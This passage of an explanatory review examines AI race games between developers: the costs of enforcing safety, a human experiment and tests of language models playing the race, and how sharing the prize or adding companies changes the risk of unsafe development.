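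Punishment also looks cheaper in these models than it would be in practice, because the institution always knows who is cooperating. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge could be expensive. An AI regulator has to keep inspecting developers after they have all become safe, since some would otherwise go back to skipping precautions. If an inspection costs 1 per developer per round, monitoring 100 developers costs 100 a round indefinitely. Imposing a penalty of 25 on one offender costs 25 a round, and only until the offender changes its behaviour. Most of the spending may therefore go on inspecting developers that are already safe.

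The cost models also differ in that they treat cooperation as the goal and calculate the cheapest way to reach it. In the innovation zone, an institution that used even the cheapest policy for reaching 99 per cent safety would be spending money to make developers worse off. An institution therefore has to decide whether safety is worth paying for before it looks for the cheapest policy.

*Voluntary safety commitments* leaves to future work the question of how an institution could achieve a desired level of safety at the lowest cost. No study published since appears to have answered it for the race game. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators together, but it doesn't fully capture the race between companies.

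The payoffs set an upper limit on what enforcement is worth. At p_r = 0.6, moving the whole population from unsafe to safe development raises earnings per developer from 30.8 to 51 a round, so a regulator could spend up to about 20 on each developer every round before the cost exceeded the gain. At p_r = 0.4 the limit is about 5, and below 0.34 it is zero. Counting harm to the public would raise these limits.

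## Tests of the race game with people and language models

The results on incentives so far come from calculations about developers that copy whoever earns more. In 2026, two studies tested the race game, one with people and one with language models. Neither let players punish or reward each other, so they give only indirect evidence about incentives, from how players respond to risk, a rival's choices and being ahead or behind.

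### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the research platform Prolific, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played one race against a stranger, acting as a company developing a technology. The race used the same speeds and round payoffs as the running example, so a player earned 1.4 more per round by choosing UNSAFE, whatever the rival did.

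The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, which gives an average of nine rounds. There was no finishing line, so the player who had gone further when the race ended won 100 units, worth £2. Tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE. Losers kept their round income and faced no risk of a setback.

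The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. One value falls in each of the three zones, although the boundaries differ from those of the running example because unsafe play does not end this race sooner. Two always-safe players earn 59 each on average and two always-unsafe players earn (1 − p_r) × 68 each, so safety is better for the pair when p_r exceeds 0.13. The risk-dominance threshold for the same payoffs is about 0.66.

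| Maximum risk | Zone | UNSAFE choices predicted | UNSAFE choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | innovation | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | dilemma | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | compliance | 2% | 56% |

The predictions come from an evolutionary model of this game with strong selection (β = 2), and the observed figures cover the second round onwards. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would play SAFE more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but people did not. The sample was large enough to make a fall in unsafe play of more than about 5 percentage points unlikely, while the model predicted a fall of 96 points.

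The difference between the 10 per cent group and the others is less secure than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

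### Rivals, first moves and falling behind

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had participants choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play UNSAFE. Other features of the race predicted their choices better. Converted into odds, one of the main regressions gives these estimates for each choice after the first round:

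| Predictor | Odds of playing UNSAFE multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played UNSAFE in the last round | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| Player chose UNSAFE in round 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Player chose UNSAFE in the last round | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Each step towards a riskier gamble | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

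The rival's last move stands out as a predictor, since a player with an even chance of playing UNSAFE after a safe move would have about a 70 per cent chance after an unsafe one. The preregistered regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, estimates a smaller effect, a factor of 1.3 with an interval from 1.0 to 1.8. It isn't clear which estimate is better. Strangers paired at random have little in common except their influence on each other, so adjusting for differences between pairs may remove part of the effect the regression is meant to isolate.

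The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The table shows no clear effect of having a lead. An effect appears only when the regression allows it to vary with both players' previous moves. If both had just played SAFE, each step ahead lowers a player's odds of playing UNSAFE by about 26 per cent (p = 0.048). If the player had just played UNSAFE, the estimated effect is reversed, and leaders are more likely to play UNSAFE again. That could be because people who often play UNSAFE tend to take the lead.

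Fear is also only one possible explanation. Under these rules, a player who is going to lose can't suffer a setback, so playing UNSAFE earns an extra 1.4 a round at no risk and might win back the lead. A trailing player who only wanted to earn more would play UNSAFE too. Real developers that fall behind can still cause disasters and suffer from them.

All these patterns come from exploratory analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting them as causal. They conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. The experiment could not test this directly, because every group raced for the same prize under the same rules.

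### The fitted evolutionary model

To explain the choices, the researchers built an evolutionary model with four strategies: AS, AU, the conditionally safe developer, and a strategy that starts with UNSAFE and then copies its rival's last move. With strong selection, AU dominates at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the strategy that starts with UNSAFE at 60 per cent, and the conditionally safe developer at 90 per cent.

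Always playing SAFE is never an equilibrium, even at the 90 per cent risk level. Against an always-safe player, a player can do better by playing UNSAFE once and then copying its opponent. Both play SAFE after the first round, so the second player stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race, it earns 110.4 if it avoids a setback. With a 10 per cent chance of a setback, it averages about 99, compared with 59 if it had played SAFE throughout.

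The model fits the experiment best with much weaker selection (β = 0.01) and frequent random changes of strategy, and it then reproduces the small difference between the two higher risks. This is only modest support for the model, since players using the four strategies in equal numbers would choose UNSAFE half the time, not far from the 56 to 64 per cent observed. The experiment also did not test the approach's central assumption, that players imitate higher earners, because participants played one race each and never saw what anyone outside it earned.

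### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, most of them small, inexpensive versions. Each model played against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. For people, it was 56 per cent.

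Responses to risk differed just as much:

| Player | UNSAFE at 10% risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played UNSAFE less often as the risk rose, but still played it most of the time at 90 per cent, where two players who always play UNSAFE earn 6.8 each instead of 59. Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE almost always at 10 per cent and almost never at 90, and its overall average suggests that it also played SAFE at 60. This pattern is the best policy for the pair at each level of risk, but the model raced only its own copy, so it never had to deal with a less careful rival.

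Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. When the researchers grouped races by their sequence of moves and positions, they found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all the analysed Claude Opus 5 races fell into just two. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's moves.

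Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model showed the steady decline in safety that the theory predicts as competitors are added. GPT-5.4-nano was far less safe in these groups than in pairs, but the instructions and payoffs also differed, so the number of rivals may not be the reason.

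Some models responded more to how the instructions described the company's executive than to the level of risk. Pham and colleagues varied the description from very cautious to very willing to take risks, and unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points between the two extremes, depending on the model. The 98-point rise was in GPT-5.4-nano, whose play had changed by only about 1 point when the maximum risk was raised from 10 to 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 responded more to the risk, which changed its play by nearly 100 points, compared with 82 for the description.

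It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the researchers report a full test of understanding only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among them. Qwen answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those about how a round changes the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. Its play also depended on the labels. When the letters P and Q replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE, changing the story around the game altered Qwen's play only if P stood for SAFE.

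### What this suggests about punishment and reward

No published experiment appears to have let players punish or reward each other in an AI race. The human experiment came from a Teesside University project, *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*. The project was meant to test sanctions, rewards and safety agreements with people, but its only listed publication is the theoretical paper on auditors. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play developers, regulators and users under different regulatory arrangements, but the developers do not race each other. The models were less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted.

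We can therefore only infer how people would respond to fines. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent lowers an always-unsafe player's expected earnings against a safe player by about 36 units, over a third of the prize, yet people did not become noticeably safer. A fine that developers pay only occasionally, or long after the offence, might be just as easy to ignore. An immediate fine could work better, since participants saw their round payoffs at once but learned of a setback only at the end.

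The argument is stronger for sanctions that change who is ahead. In the 2021 model, a punisher that loses as much speed as its rival can make safety risk-dominant by stopping the race, but this works because always-unsafe developers keep offending. A developer that plays UNSAFE once and then copies a safe punisher can be punished in only one round, so the sanction has to take away more than the advantage gained. If both lose the same speed in that round, the offender keeps its half-step lead and takes the whole prize. If the punisher loses 0.3 and the offender 1, the punisher moves 0.2 of a step ahead and wins.

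Slowing a rival might also provoke more unsafe play, probably depending on the size and reliability of the penalty. If every unsafe move sets a developer back more than half a step, UNSAFE becomes the slower choice and can't help it catch up. If the penalty is smaller, or the rival often escapes it, the rival falls behind but UNSAFE remains its fastest way to catch up. A developer with no hope of winning would still gain 1.4 a round from UNSAFE under the experiment's rules. Fines on round income do little to deter a likely winner, but they could matter for developers that can no longer win.

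The regression estimate for people who had just played UNSAFE suggests that falling behind makes them safer. But it mixes the effect of position with the effect of the habits that led to it, so it cannot show whether position is the cause. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen players a head start or moving some of them back a step.

The players might also retaliate. Abbink (2019) reports a laboratory arms race in which two players buy weapons and the better-armed one can pay to destroy nearly all of the other's earning potential. A balance of power was effective at keeping the peace. Being able to trade made attacks less likely but did not necessarily stop players from arming. Players could attack an opponent who had done nothing wrong, so attacks in this game are closer to sabotage than to punishment for unsafe development.

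The strong response to a rival's last move could make incentives more effective than the models predict, because AS and AU developers never respond in this way. If the response is causal, a reward or punishment that gets one developer to play SAFE should make its rival safer as well. But the response works in both directions, so an unpunished unsafe move could also make the rival less safe.

### If developers could share the market

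Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticise existing models for concentrating on races in which the winner takes all or most of the prize. Two of the reviewers, Han and Lenaerts, helped to create the race models. The reviewers point out that open and proprietary AI systems exist side by side, with different uses and prices. Companies can also cooperate on safety tests or agree to share exceptional profits, and the reviewers ask when such schemes would reduce the pressure to race.

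A small change to the race game gives a rough answer. Suppose the winner gets a share w of the prize and the loser gets the rest. Both collect when the faster developer finishes, and a safe loser keeps its share even if the winner's gamble ends in disaster. Leaving out market income, AS is risk-dominant over AU when

B/(2W) + (1 − w)sB/W > (1 − p_r) × (wsB/W + sB/(2W)),

or

p_r > 1 − (1 + 2(1 − w)s)/((1 + 2w)s).

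For s = 1.5, this gives:

| Winner's share of the prize | Safety risk-dominant when p_r exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.17 |

At 60 per cent the dilemma zone disappears, because safety becomes risk-dominant exactly where it is better for the group. For any s, this happens when the two developers divide the prize in proportion to their speeds, as they already divide the market income. A more equal split makes safety spread into the innovation zone, where unsafe development is better for the group, and so has the same effect as over-regulation.

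Sharing the prize would also make the punisher lose more by punishing, because it would have a share of the prize to lose. When the winner takes everything and p_r = 0.6, the punisher loses 1.6 a round by stopping the race and the unsafe rival loses 61. If the winner gets 60 per cent, the punisher loses about 62 and the rival about 37. Punishment that is inefficient in speed would therefore no longer mean only a small loss for the punisher.

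An economic model without imitation points the same way. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a prize, but does not guarantee it. A company accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least

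Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds. With Gan's figures, the first term is 0.75 percentage points and the second 7.5, so the contest for the prize accounts for most of the reluctance to slow down.

| How much arriving early matters | Probability of catastrophe |
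|---|---|
| twice the baseline | 81% |
| baseline | 75% |
| half the baseline | 49% |
| not at all | 12% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption from a published scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also finds that races are generally at least as dangerous, and often more so, when small leads strongly affect who wins.

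Adding more developers would not by itself make the race safer. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter, provided the prize for being first is enormous. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. A policy that helps new companies enter the market without reducing the prize for being first could therefore make unsafe development more common.
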